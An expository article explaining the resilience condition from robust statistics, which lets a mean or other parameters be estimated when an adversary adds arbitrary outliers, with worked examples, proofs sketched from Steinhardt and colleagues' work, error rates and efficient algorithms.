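# Resilience: a criterion for learning from data with arbitrary outliers

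## The contamination problem and the definition of resilience

A set of data points is resilient if deleting any small fraction of them changes their average very little. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) defined this property in *Resilience* and proved that it is enough for estimating an average from data to which an adversary has added arbitrary points. They presented the work in 2018 at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference. It belongs to robust statistics, the study of how to learn from data when some of the data is wrong. The errors may be accidental, like natural outliers in biological datasets, or deliberate, like false examples planted in the training data of a machine-learning system.

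Steinhardt and colleagues set the problem up as a game between Alice, the adversary, and Bob, who has to estimate a mean. Alice receives a set S of (1−ε)n points in d-dimensional space. She knows Bob's method, and she adds εn points of her own wherever she likes before passing all n points to him. Bob must estimate μ, the mean of S, as closely as he can without knowing which points are Alice's. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the n points that Alice adds. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, Bob receives 90 clean points and 10 of Alice's.

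If S can be any set, Bob loses, because Alice can put her points as far away as she likes and Bob cannot tell whether a distant point was in S from the start. He therefore needs an assumption about S, preferably a weak one, that limits how badly Alice can mislead him.

### Why discarding distant points is not enough

The ordinary average fails here because Alice can move it as far as she wants with a single point. If 99 points have an average of 0 and she adds one point at 1,000,000, the average becomes 10,000.

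In one dimension this is easy to repair. Adding ten points to ninety shifts the median by at most five places in the ordering of the clean points, however far out the added points lie. Another remedy is the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest few per cent of the values and averages the rest. University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) proves that, given enough data, the median has an error proportional to ε when the clean data follow a Gaussian (the bell curve), and that the trimmed mean has an error proportional to √ε when only a bound on the clean data's variance is known.

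In many dimensions, the natural counterpart of trimming is to discard every point that lies far from most of the others. If S has diameter ρ, this gives Bob an error of order ερ. But the diameter usually grows with the dimension. Opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are √d apart. In a standard Gaussian, each coordinate has variance 1, so the squared distance of a point from the mean is a sum of d terms that average 1 each, and the distance is typically near √d. For d = 10,000, √d is 100, and almost all points lie in a thin shell at distances between 98 and 102 from the mean.

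Bob therefore cannot set his cutoff below about 100 without discarding the clean data. Alice knows this, so she puts her tenth of the points in a single spot at distance 100. Judged by distance, each looks like a clean point, but together they shift the average by 0.1 × 100 = 10. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* uses this as its standard hard case, where the error is of order ε√d. If Alice had scattered her points in random directions at the same distance, Bob might have been unable to identify them, but they would have mostly cancelled out and barely moved the average. So Bob can miss bad points as long as he catches the ones that pull the average in the same direction.

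Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error with the same √d factor. Each coordinate is off by about ε, so the errors over d coordinates combine to about ε√d (University of Washington, *Lecture 3*, 2025).

### Robust estimation before 2017

Statisticians, notably Peter Huber and John Tukey, took up the problem in the 1960s. In Huber's contamination model, which is still used, each observation comes from the right distribution with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary, unknown distribution with probability ε. Much of the early work aimed at a high breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can drive an estimator's error to infinity. But a high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a small error. The coordinatewise median has the best possible breakdown point, one half, in every dimension d, yet its error can be of order ε√d.

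Tukey's own proposal did much better. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. On Gaussian data its error is of order ε, with no factor of √d. However, it is NP-hard to compute for arbitrary points, so in practice running times grow very quickly with the dimension. Most other classical estimators with good guarantees have the same problem. Huber suggested that their failure to give a timely answer could itself be called a form of breakdown, in a passage reproduced in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*.

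David Donoho and Richard Liu gave a more general method in 1988, the minimum distance estimator. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, explain it as a projection. The statistician fixes in advance a family of well-behaved distributions, finds the member nearest to the observed distribution, and reports that member's mean. "Nearest" means nearest in total variation distance (TV distance), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the true distribution belongs to the family and the adversary has moved it by at most ε. The nearest member is then also within ε of the observed distribution, so it is within 2ε of the true one. The error is therefore at most the modulus of continuity, which is the largest gap between the means of two family members within 2ε of each other. This bound depends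 on ε but not on how the adversary changed the distribution. The statistician still has to choose a family for which the gap is small, and the classical papers mostly chose Gaussians and closely related distributions.

None of these methods ran fast in high dimension. Existing efficient methods had errors that grew as a power of the dimension d, so the fraction of outliers they could tolerate shrank as d rose. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms without that defect, for Gaussians, distributions with independent binary coordinates, and certain mixtures. For the mean of Gaussian data, their error is of order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of dimension. At about the same time, Lai, Rao and Vempala reached an error of √(ε log d) for the broader class of distributions with bounded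 fourth moments.

Steinhardt and colleagues found the new methods complex and tied to particular assumptions about the distribution. They wanted one simple condition on S. An early form of it appeared in a proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues, who needed to show that every subset containing a 1−ε share of a large Gaussian sample has a mean close to the true one. Their proof also used stronger requirements, but the 2017 paper keeps only this one.

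### Adding points and replacing them

Alice is a fairly weak adversary because she only adds points. A stronger adversary inspects the clean sample and replaces an ε fraction of it with arbitrary points. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* calls this the strong contamination model.

A small example shows the difference between adding points and replacing them. Suppose half the clean points are at −1 and half at +1, and the adversary uses only these two values, so no point looks unusual. If Alice, who can only add points, adds 10 at +1 to 45 at −1 and 45 at +1, the average of all 100 becomes 0.1. If the harsher adversary starts with 50 at each value and replaces 10 of the points at −1 with points at +1, the average becomes 0.2. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) points out a subtler difference. If the adversary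 only adds points, the clean points in the data are still independent draws from the true distribution. An adversary who chooses which clean points to remove breaks this property, so proofs that rely on independence fail.

Deletion alone is the mildest of these attacks. Removing one point moves an average far only if that point was already extreme, whereas adding one can move it any distance. Resilience is a condition on deletions, and the next section explains why it also protects against additions.

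### The definition

The definition of resilience measures distance with a norm, which can be any reasonable way of assigning a length ‖x‖ to a vector x. The ℓ₂ norm is the familiar straight-line length, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5. The ℓ₁ norm adds the absolute values of the coordinates, which gives 7, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value, which gives 4. The ℓ₁ norm suits data that represent probabilities, because half the ℓ₁ distance between two lists of probabilities is their TV distance.

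Definition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues runs as follows. A set S of points x_i is (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if, for every subset T of S that holds at least a 1−ε share of the points,

‖ (1/|T|) Σ_{i∈T} (x_i − μ) ‖ ≤ σ.

In words, every large subset of S has a mean within σ of μ. A probability distribution is (σ, ε)-resilient if the same bound holds for its mean conditional on any event of probability at least 1−ε. The mean of S is within σ of μ, because S is a subset of itself, but the two need not be equal. In applications, μ is often the true mean of the distribution that produced S, which differs slightly from the sample mean. For a given set, σ*(ε) denotes the smallest σ for which the set is (σ, ε)-resilient.

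In the earlier set of 45 points at −1 and 45 at +1, deleting ten points shifts the mean furthest when all ten come from the same side. This leaves 35 points on one side and 45 on the other, so the mean is 10/80 = 0.125 from 0. Ten points are 1/9 of the original ninety, so the set is (0.125, 1/9)-resilient around 0.

A set with 89 points at 0 and one at 900 has a mean of 10. Deleting the distant point drops the mean to 0. Choosing a different centre can reduce σ only to 5.625, because subsets of 80 or more points have means as low as 0 and as high as 11.25, and the best centre is the midpoint.

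Suppose the clean set has 89 points at 0 and one at 900, and Alice adds ten points at 0. Bob sees 99 points at 0 and one at 900. He would see the same data if the clean set were 90 points at 0 and Alice had added nine more zeros and the 900. The clean mean is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, so any estimate Bob gives is off by at least 5 in one of them.

The definition also works when an adversary replaces points, but with worse constants. The University of Washington notes show that if the clean data is resilient to the loss of a 2ε fraction of its points, instead of ε, the error can be kept to a small multiple of σ for any ε below one quarter.

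### Resilience as a condition on tails

Checking the definition directly would mean going through every large subset, and there are far too many. Two lemmas in the 2017 paper replace this check with a feasible calculation.

Lemma 10 connects deleting an ε share of the points with keeping only an ε share. The overall mean is a weighted average of the mean of the points that stay and the mean of the points that go, so the two groups balance around it like weights on a seesaw:

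(1−ε) × (mean of the kept points − μ) = −ε × (mean of the deleted points − μ).

If μ is the mean of a set and deleting any ε share of the points moves the mean by at most σ, then the mean of any ε share is at most (1−ε)/ε × σ away from μ. The converse also holds. In the example with 45 points on each side, the factor is 8. After 10 points at −1 are deleted, the remaining 80 points have a mean of 0.125, and the deleted points are eight times as far from μ on the other side. If distances are measured from a centre other than the mean, the factor rises to (2−ε)/ε and the converse need not hold. Resilience therefore also bounds the means of small subsets, though more loosely, which is useful when Alice controls most of the data.

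The other lemma needs the dual norm. For a given norm on data points, the dual norm ‖v‖* of a direction v is the largest inner product of v with any point of norm at most 1. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ₁ is ℓ∞. The norm of any vector x equals the largest inner product ⟨x, v⟩ over directions v with ‖v‖* ≤ 1. For example, (3, 4) has ℓ₁ norm 7, attained at v = (1, 1), and ℓ₂ norm 5, attained at v = (0.6, 0.8). We can therefore measure how far a mean has moved in d dimensions by looking at its movement along one direction at a time.

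Along a single direction v each point becomes a single number, ⟨x − μ, v⟩, and the most damaging deletion is obvious: remove the ε share of points that lie furthest out. By the seesaw rule, this moves the mean by ε/(1−ε) times the average of the numbers removed. Lemma 3 puts the pieces together. A distribution is (σ, ε)-resilient around its mean exactly when, in every direction of dual norm at most 1, the top ε tail has an average of at most (1−ε)/ε × σ. Equivalently,

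σ*(ε) = ε/(1−ε) × (the largest such tail average over all directions).

Resilience means thin tails in every direction. (The proof in the paper's appendix inverts the factor, giving (1−ε)/ε, but the statements of both lemmas correctly imply ε/(1−ε), as used here.) Bounded variance is enough to ensure such tails. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, a tail of probability ε has an average of at most 1/√ε, so σ is at most about 0.35 when ε = 0.1.

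For a standard Gaussian and the ℓ₂ norm, σ is easy to calculate because the projection onto any unit vector is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. The top tenth of that distribution starts at 1.28 and has a mean of 1.755, so for ε = 0.1, σ = (0.1/0.9) × 1.755 ≈ 0.195. This value doesn't depend on the dimension. At d = 10,000, a typical point lies about 100 from the mean, but deleting a tenth of the distribution moves the mean by at most 0.195.

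Alice's pile at distance 100 stands out along its own direction, where nearly all the clean points lie within 3 or 4 of zero. Distance from the centre did not reveal it. The contaminated data as a whole is far from resilient, because deleting her tenth of the points moves the mean by 10, about fifty times the most that deleting a tenth of a Gaussian could move it.

The figure of 0.195 is for the distribution itself, and a finite sample comes near it only if the sample is large. The average of 100 draws from a Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions is about √(10,000/100) = 10 away from the true mean, even before anyone deletes any points. Reducing this sampling error to 0.195 takes about 260,000 draws.

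## What resilience makes possible, and whether it is necessary

Resilience limits how far deleting points can move the mean. It also protects Bob when Alice adds points, because any large resilient subset of the data he receives must have a centre close to the clean mean, even if it includes some of Alice's points. The method in Proposition 2 of Steinhardt and colleagues is therefore to find such a subset and report its centre.

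### Finding any large resilient subset

Suppose ε is below one half, and let σ be σ*(ε/(1−ε)), a property of the clean set S. Bob searches the subsets of (1−ε)n points until he finds one, S′, that is (σ, ε/(1−ε))-resilient around some centre μ′. One exists because S itself qualifies. If he doesn't know σ, he takes the subset that is resilient with the smallest value of σ.

Take n = 100 and ε = 0.1. S and S′ each leave out ten of the 100 points, so they share at least 80. Those 80 points are 8/9 of S, which means that going from S to the overlap deletes at most a 1/9 share, and 1/9 is ε/(1−ε). Because S is resilient, the mean of the overlap is within σ of μ. Because S′ is resilient, the same mean is within σ of μ′. By the triangle inequality,

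‖μ′ − μ‖ ≤ 2σ*(ε/(1−ε)).

Bob doesn't learn which points are Alice's, and ten of them may be in S′, but they can't move its mean far if S′ is resilient. For a standard Gaussian, σ*(1/9) is about 0.213, so with enough data Bob's error is at most about 0.43 in any dimension, whereas Alice's pile at distance 100 moved the ordinary average by 10.

The search is infeasible because there are 17 trillion ways to choose 90 points from 100, and about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 900 from 1,000. Proposition 2 is an information-theoretic result, meaning that it describes what can be learned from the data with no limit on computing time.

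### When most of the data is bad

Once Alice controls half the points, she can add a copy of S shifted far away. Both halves are then equally resilient and Bob cannot tell them apart, so no method can guarantee him a good answer, though he can choose a half at random and be right half the time.

The other part of Proposition 2 extends this to any clean fraction α of the data. Here σ stands for σ*(α/4). By Lemma 10, any subset holding at least an α/4 share of S has a mean within 8σ/α of μ. Bob gathers disjoint groups of at least αn/2 points each. Every group must have a centre μ_j such that any α/2 share of the group has a mean within 8σ/α of μ_j. He stops when he can add no further group, which leaves at most 2/α groups.

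At least one of the centres is close to μ. If αn/2 or more clean points were left out of every group, they would form a valid group of their own, because an α/2 share of them is at least α²n/4 points, or an α/4 share of S. Bob would then have added that group. So the groups must contain at least αn/2 clean points in total. Since the groups hold at most n points altogether, clean points make up at least an α/2 share of some group. The mean of those clean points is within 8σ/α of both μ and the group's centre μ_j, so μ_j is within 16σ/α of μ. If Bob picks a centre at random, he succeeds with probability at least α/2.

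With α = 0.2, Bob has at most ten candidates, and one of them is within 80σ*(0.05) of the truth. If the clean data have variance 1 in every direction, this distance is at most about 18. The constants are crude, but the bound doesn't depend on the dimension. A few points that Bob knows to be clean could help him choose among the candidates.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar first showed in 2016, for a crowdsourcing problem, that learning is possible when only a minority of the data is clean. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant extended the result to mean estimation and several other problems in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). One use is for mixtures, where the data come from several distributions and the points aren't labelled by source. If three components each supply a third of the data, Bob can treat each in turn as the clean set and the other two as Alice's outliers. With α = 1/3,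 a single list of at most six candidates contains one near each of the three means, provided each component is resilient.

### Is resilience necessary?

As the earlier example with one point at 900 showed, Bob cannot avoid some error when his assumptions allow two clean sets that fit the same data. Deleting points can produce such a pair. If his assumptions allow the clean set to be either all 100 points he receives or some 90 of them whose mean is 4 away from the mean of all 100, his estimate is off by at least 2 in one of the two cases.

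This works for any assumption that still holds after deletion, meaning that every large subset of an admissible set is also admissible. Under such an assumption, no method can guarantee an error below half the distance that deletions can move the mean, so resilience is necessary up to constant factors. Zhu and colleagues show that resilience itself nearly meets this condition. If a distribution is (σ, 2ε−ε²)-resilient around its mean, deleting an ε share leaves a distribution that is (2σ, ε)-resilient around its own mean.

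Bounds on moments carry over in the same way, with slightly worse constants. A distribution has kth moments bounded by σ_k if the average of |⟨x−μ, v⟩|^k is at most σ_k^k for every unit vector v. Resilience then gives an error of order σ_k ε^(1−1/k), and no estimator can improve on that order. In the hard case, a fraction ε of the distribution is about σ_k ε^(−1/k) away from zero and the rest is at zero. The distant points contribute about σ_k ε^(1−1/k) to the mean, and Bob can't tell whether they are real data or outliers.

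For subgaussian distributions, whose tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian's, the error from resilience is of order ε√log(1/ε), and Zhu and colleagues prove that this is optimal too. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), Steinhardt describes the bounds from resilience as tight "in many cases".

| What Bob knows about the clean distribution | Order of error from resilience | Best possible order | Best order at ε = 0.01, without constants |
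|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | √ε | √ε | 0.1 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Subgaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Exactly Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | 0.01 |

The Gaussian is the exception because a Gaussian with its upper tail cut off is no longer a Gaussian. If Bob knows the distribution's exact shape, he can rule out the truncated version, and the argument from deletion no longer applies. The Tukey median uses this to reach an error of order ε.

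In one dimension, the ordinary median is enough. If Alice adds a tenth of the data far out on one side (ε = 0.1), the median moves to the 55.6th percentile of the clean distribution, which is 0.14 from the centre. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because two Gaussians 0.28 apart overlap so much that Alice can make both produce the same contaminated distribution. Resilience guaranteed an error of at most 0.43, about 3 times as large. At ε = 0.001, the median's error is 0.0013 and the resilience guarantee is 0.0067, so the ratio grows slowly, to about 5.

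Symmetry can make a good estimate possible even without thin tails. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and no finite σ makes it resilient. Its median is still a good estimate of its centre. When half the probability lies within 1 of the centre and a tenth of the data is bad, the median moves by at most 0.18. Here too, deleting one tail would break the assumption of symmetry.

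Resilience is close to necessary if we assume only that the distribution has thin tails, but it is unnecessary if we can justify an assumption about the distribution's shape. For most real data, an assumption about shape is much harder to justify than one about tails.

### From a distribution to a sample

The rates in the table treat the data as unlimited. Proposition 4 of Steinhardt and colleagues carries resilience over from a distribution to n independent draws. It involves two further quantities. B is a radius that a draw exceeds with probability at most ε/2. M is the number of directions needed to stand in for all of them, in the sense that the largest projection of any vector onto these M directions is at least half its norm. If the distribution is (σ, ε)-resilient around its mean, for ε below one half, then with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−εn/6) some (1−ε)n of the draws form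 a (σ′, ε)-resilient set, where σ′ is of order

σ × [1 + √(log(M/δ)/(ε²n)) + (B/σ) × log(M/δ)/n].

The guarantee covers only a subset of the sample because a heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces a draw far enough out to spoil the whole sample. Bob counts the leftover εn draws as Alice's. The proof discards draws beyond B, then splits the projections onto each of the M directions into small and large values. Standard concentration inequalities control the small values, and resilience limits how much the large ones can contribute.

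In the ℓ₂ norm, log M is of order d, and with bounded kth moments, B/σ is of order √d/ε. The last term in the brackets is then of order d^1.5/(εn), so Bob needs about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² draws. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is ten million plus one million, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues thought the d^1.5 was an artefact of their proof and that d log d should be enough.

Zhu and colleagues later removed it. For a fixed probability of failure, their error is of order ε^(1−1/k) + √(d/n), treating σ_k as a constant, so about d/ε^(2−2/k) draws are enough. With bounded variance and the same d and ε, this is 100,000 draws, ignoring constants. The obstacle was that a sample's kth moments stabilize only after about d^(k/2) draws, or 100 million for k = 4, because the kth power magnifies a few large values. Zhu and colleagues replaced the kth power with a function that matches it up to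 a cutoff and is linear beyond it. The function's average stabilizes after about d draws, and a bound on that average still implies resilience.

### Discrete distributions and graphs

Because the definition allows any norm, Steinhardt and colleagues could apply it to problems that don't look like estimating a mean. One is learning an unknown distribution π over m possible values from bundles of k draws, each either wholly clean or wholly bad. A bundle might be all the ratings from one user. Each bundle becomes a list of frequencies. With five possible values, for example, (2, 4, 2) becomes (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3, 0). The mean of the clean lists is π, and the ℓ₁ norm measures the error in TV distance.

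If we average all the bundles, Alice's add an error of at most ε, whatever she puts in them. Resilience reduces this to order ε√(log(1/ε)/k), given about m√k/ε + m/ε² bundles. The frequencies in a clean bundle of 100 draws vary ten times less than single draws do, so Alice has to keep her bundles much closer to π for them to pass as clean. With k = 1, the method does no better than the plain average.

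Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant had studied the semi-random block model, a network of n vertices that contains an unknown set S of αn good vertices. Good vertices link to one another with probability a/n and to the bad vertices with a lower probability b/n. Links from the bad vertices can be arbitrary. The task is to find S.

Each vertex's outgoing links form a row of zeros and ones. The rows of the good vertices are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is a/n at the positions in S and b/n elsewhere, so estimating this mean reveals S. Steinhardt and colleagues measure distance by the sum of the αn largest coordinates in absolute value. Bob keeps the positions where his estimated mean exceeds the midpoint, (a+b)/(2n). By Corollary 26, with probability of order α, the number of misclassified vertices divided by αn is at most of order

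√( a log(2/α) / (α²(a−b)²) ).

The paper's introduction leaves out the square root, but the proof includes it. Because of the root, halving the error requires four times the signal (a−b)²/a. With or without the root, the bound becomes useful when the signal is well above log(2/α)/α², which is about 300 for α = 0.1. The efficient algorithm of 2017 needed log(2/α)/α³, or about 3,000. Researchers conjecture that in the classical version of the model, where the bad vertices are not adversarial, efficient recovery becomes possible at 1/α², or 100.

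### Low-rank structure

Many datasets vary mostly along a few directions, and analysts often want the k-dimensional subspace that best captures the data. Let X_S be the matrix whose columns are the clean points. Its singular values, in decreasing order, measure the variation along successive directions. The (k+1)th, s_{k+1}, is the smallest error any k-dimensional subspace can leave.

Deletions threaten this task differently, because deleting a single point can remove a direction entirely if no other point in S has a component along it. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore call S δ-rank-resilient if, for every subset T containing at least a 1−δ fraction of its points, the columns of X_T span the same space as those of X_S and ‖X_T†X_S‖₂ ≤ 2. Here † marks the pseudoinverse, and the norm is the largest singular value. This means linear combinations of the points in T can reproduce all of S without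 large coefficients, so no direction of variation depends on a small group of points.

Theorem 9 applies when δ is at most 1/3 and the n observed points include a δ-rank-resilient set S of (1−δ)n points. An efficient algorithm then finds a matrix P of rank at most 15k with

‖(I−P)X_S‖₂ = O(s_{k+1}).

With unlimited computing time and slightly stronger rank-resilience, rank k is enough and the error is at most 2s_{k+1}. Earlier guarantees depended on the largest singular values, so they were weak for the common kind of dataset with several large singular values and many small ones.

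### Beyond the mean

Rank-resilience was built for one task, but Zhu and colleagues gave a recipe for many in the version of their paper published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2022. They start by restating the overlap argument for distributions. If p₁ and p₂ are within TV distance η of each other, then deleting at most an η share of either one and rescaling can produce the same midpoint distribution r. Suppose p₁ puts probability 0.5 on each of −1 and +1, while p₂ puts 0.4 on −1 and 0.6 on +1. Deleting 0.1 at −1 from p₁, or 0.1 at +1 from p₂, leaves 0.4 at −1 and 0.5 at +1, which rescale to 4/9 and 5/9. If both distributions are (σ, η)-resilient around their means, each mean is within σ of the mean of r, so the two means are within 2σ of each other.

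This bounds the modulus of continuity, and therefore the error of the minimum distance estimator, which picks the resilient distribution nearest to the data. The estimator needs a change for finite samples, because the TV distance between a continuous distribution and any sample from it is always 1. Zhu and colleagues either compare distributions only by the probabilities they give to half-spaces, or enlarge the family to include typical samples.

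For a general task, let L(p, θ) be the loss from using parameters θ when the true distribution is p, and let θ*(p) be the best parameters for p. Generalized resilience consists of two conditions, which must hold for every r that results from deleting at most an η share of p:

- L(r, θ*(p)) ≤ ρ₁, so the best parameters for p also do well after deletion.
- If L(r, θ) ≤ ρ₁ for some θ, then L(p, θ) ≤ ρ₂, so parameters that do well after deletion also do well on p.

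If two such distributions, p₁ and p₂, are within η of each other, the condition on p₁ implies that the best parameters for p₁ do well on the midpoint. The condition on p₂ then implies that these parameters also do well on p₂, so the modulus is at most ρ₂. For the mean, ρ₁ = σ and ρ₂ = 2σ, and the second condition follows from the triangle inequality.

Linear regression needs a separate assumption to ensure that coefficients that fit well after a small share of the records is deleted also fit the full data well. Suppose a feature is zero in all but an ε share of the records. If those records are deleted, any coefficient for that feature fits equally well, including ones that do badly on the full data. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the fourth moment of the features in every direction be at most a constant times the square of the second moment. If the noise also has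 a bounded fourth moment, the excess squared error is of order ε, whereas earlier work under the same assumptions had reached an error of order √ε.

An adversary might also shift all of the data slightly, as a miscalibrated sensor might. The Wasserstein distance W₁ between two distributions is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. An adversary with a W₁ budget of ε can move the mean by at most ε, so the ordinary average is good enough. Second moments are more fragile. Moving a thousandth of the data from the origin to a distance of 1,000 uses only 1 unit of the W₁ budget, but adds 1,000 to the second moment in that direction.

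Deletion has no direct meaning here, so Zhu and colleagues looked for an equivalent. Deleting a tail has the same effect on the mean as moving the tail's points to the new mean. For W₁ they therefore allow points to move an average distance of at most ε, and only in ways that bring the quantity in question, such as a squared projection, towards its new mean. Any two distributions within ε of each other have a midpoint that both can reach by such movements. It is found by moving each point of one distribution towards its destination in the other and stopping when the quantity reaches the right level. The rest of the argument is the same as before. If the fourth moments are at most σ⁴ in every direction, the second moments can be estimated with an error of order σ^(4/3) ε^(2/3), plus a sampling error that vanishes as n grows.

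## Finding the mean efficiently

Bob's search for a resilient subset takes exponential time because there are so many subsets to try. Even checking one subset is difficult, because he would have to find the direction with the heaviest tail, and a search that improves one direction step by step can get stuck at a direction whose tail is much lighter.

Variance is much easier to check. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the points, the variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. Its largest value over all unit vectors is the top eigenvalue of Σ, which a computer can find in time polynomial in d. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore designed their efficient algorithm for sets with bounded variance. They also proved that, for many norms, every resilient set contains a large subset with bounded variance.

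### A core with bounded variance

In a general norm, a set has variance bounded by σ₀² if the average of ⟨x−μ, v⟩² is at most σ₀² for every direction v of dual norm at most 1. By the tail bound given earlier, such a set is resilient, with σ at most σ₀√ε/(1−ε), which is of order √ε.

A resilient set can have a large variance. For example, suppose a set has 9,999 points at 0 and one at 5,000. No half of the set has a mean above 1, so the set is (1, 1/2)-resilient around 0, but its variance is about 2,500. Deleting the distant point reduces the variance to zero. More generally, Theorem 5 shows that if S is (σ, 1/2)-resilient in a γ-strongly convex norm, it contains a core of at least half its points with variance at most 288σ²/γ.

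A norm is γ-strongly convex if

‖x+y‖² + ‖x−y‖² ≥ 2(‖x‖² + γ‖y‖²) for all x and y.

The ℓ₂ norm satisfies this with equality when γ = 1. The ℓ_p norm, (Σ|x_i|^p)^(1/p), satisfies it with γ = p−1 for 1 < p ≤ 2. The ℓ₁ norm fails for every positive γ because its unit ball has flat sides. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and their midpoint all have norm 1.

The theorem is surprising because a single set of deleted points has to work for every direction at once. Dropping the few points that lie far out along one direction is easy, but in high dimension Bob might delete all the points before he has dealt with every direction. The proof avoids this in three steps.

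First, resilience implies that the average of |⟨x−μ, v⟩| is at most 3σ for every v of dual norm at most 1. At least half the points lie on one side of μ along v, and resilience limits their average distance from μ in that direction. The overall mean is also close to μ, so the points on the other side cannot contribute much more.

The second step treats the choice of core as a game. One player gives each point a weight between 0 and 1, keeping at least three quarters of the total, and the other picks the direction with the largest weighted variance. By the minimax theorem, the outcome is the same if the second player moves first, provided that player may choose a mixture of directions v₁, …, v_m whose squared dual norms sum to at most 1. The first player then knows the mixture and needs to drop only the points with large r_i, where r_i is the square root of Σ_j ⟨x_i−μ, v_j⟩². If the average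 of the r_i is at most B, then at most a quarter of the points have r_i ≥ 4B, and dropping them leaves an average r_i² of at most 4B².

The third step bounds B. By Khintchine's inequality, the square root of a sum of squares is at most √2 times the average absolute value of the same terms added with random signs. For any fixed signs, the signed sum is the projection of x_i−μ onto a single direction, Σ_j ±v_j, so the bound from the first step applies. In the ℓ₂ norm, the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared length of this direction is at most 1. In other norms, strong convexity makes the dual norm smooth enough to keep the mean squared length below 1/γ. Hence B is at most 3σ√(2/γ). Turning the weights into a definite choice of points introduces a further factor of 4, and the resulting bound, 16B², is at most 288σ²/γ in any dimension.

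The standard basis e₁, …, e_n, in which each point has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, shows that the theorem's bound can fail for third moments and for norms that are not strongly convex. In the ℓ₂ norm it is (2/√n, 1/2)-resilient around 0. Whichever half of the points Bob keeps, he can project onto one of them. That point has projection 1 and the others have 0, so the average of any power of the projections is 2/n. For second moments this is consistent with the theorem, since σ² = 4/n. The third moment, however, is √n/4 times σ³ = 8/n^1.5, or 25 times for n = 10,000. In the ℓ∞ norm, which is not strongly convex, σ is only 2/n, and even the second moment is too large by a factor of n/2.

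### Reconstructing points from one another

Algorithm 1 estimates the mean in the ℓ₂ norm when the clean set S has αn points and variance at most σ₀². It relies on the mean of S being a fair approximation to every clean point. Bob gives every point a weight of 1 and then proceeds as follows.

1. He approximates each remaining point by a weighted average of the remaining points. Each average must spread over at least α(2+α)n/(4−α) points, or 84% of the data when α = 0.9. He chooses the averages that make the total squared error in the worst direction as small as possible.
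2. If that total exceeds 4σ₀²n, he reduces the weight of each point in proportion to its share of the error, so that the worst point drops to zero. He removes every point whose weight has fallen below one half and returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise he stops. If α is at least 3/4, he reports the average of the remaining points.

Along the direction of Alice's pile, the 90 clean points lie near 0 and her ten lie at 100. Her points can have at most about 12% of the weight in any average, so the best approximation to one of them is near 12, an error of about 88. Her ten squared errors total about 77,000, while the threshold is 400 if σ₀ = 1. A clean point at 2 has a squared error of at most about 4. One pass removes the pile and reduces that clean point's weight by about 0.05%.

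Alice can hide her points better than this, but Bob still loses few clean ones. He could always approximate the clean points by their own mean, so their total error is at most ασ₀²n. Therefore, whenever he reduces weights, at most a fraction α/4 of the weight he removes comes from clean points. With α = 0.9 and n = 100, at least 85 of the 90 clean points remain. The process ends after at most n passes because each pass removes at least one point.

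When Bob stops, some of Alice's points may remain. But because each average draws on most of the data, the averages nearly coincide, and all the points left have a variance of order σ₀² around a common centre. They are therefore resilient, and by the overlap argument of Proposition 2 their mean is within order σ₀√ε of μ. The constants are large, however. The proof bounds the resilience of these points by 40σ₀√ε, which is more than 12 for ε = 0.1 and σ₀ = 1. This is worse than the shift of 10 that Alice's pile caused in 10,000 dimensions, but the bound does not grow with d.

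If α is below 3/4, there may be several distinct approximations, on the order of 1/α of them. Bob reports one at random, and with probability of order α, his error is of order σ₀/α. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant had already achieved an error of order σ₀/√α in the ℓ₂ norm.

### Other norms

To use the algorithm with another norm, Bob has to maximize vᵀΣv over directions v of dual norm at most 1, which is NP-hard in general. For the ℓ₁ norm, the allowed directions form a cube with 2^d corners, and the maximum lies at one of the corners. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore assume only that Bob can compute an upper bound that is at most κ times the true maximum. For ℓ_p norms with p between 1 and 2, a result of Yurii Nesterov lets him compute such a bound with κ = π/2 by solving a semidefinite program (an efficiently solvable optimization over matrices).

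Theorem 7 then gives an error of order σ₀√(κε) in polynomial time, provided ε is at most 1/4. If the norm is also γ-strongly convex, the algorithm works for any clean fraction α, with an error of order σ₀√κ/(α√γ) and a success probability of order α. This was the first efficient method for any ℓ_p norm other than ℓ₂.

Theorem 5 extends the method to sets that are only resilient. Because the core exists, Bob can count the clean points outside it as Alice's without knowing which points belong to it. When most of the data is clean, a core of half the points leaves out too many, so Proposition 15 gives a larger one. If σ*(u) is at most σ√u for every u from ε/2 to 1/2, some core keeps a 1−ε share of the points and has variance of order σ² log(1/ε)/γ. The efficient method's error in an ℓ_p norm with p above 1 is then of order σ√(ε log(1/ε)/(p−1)).

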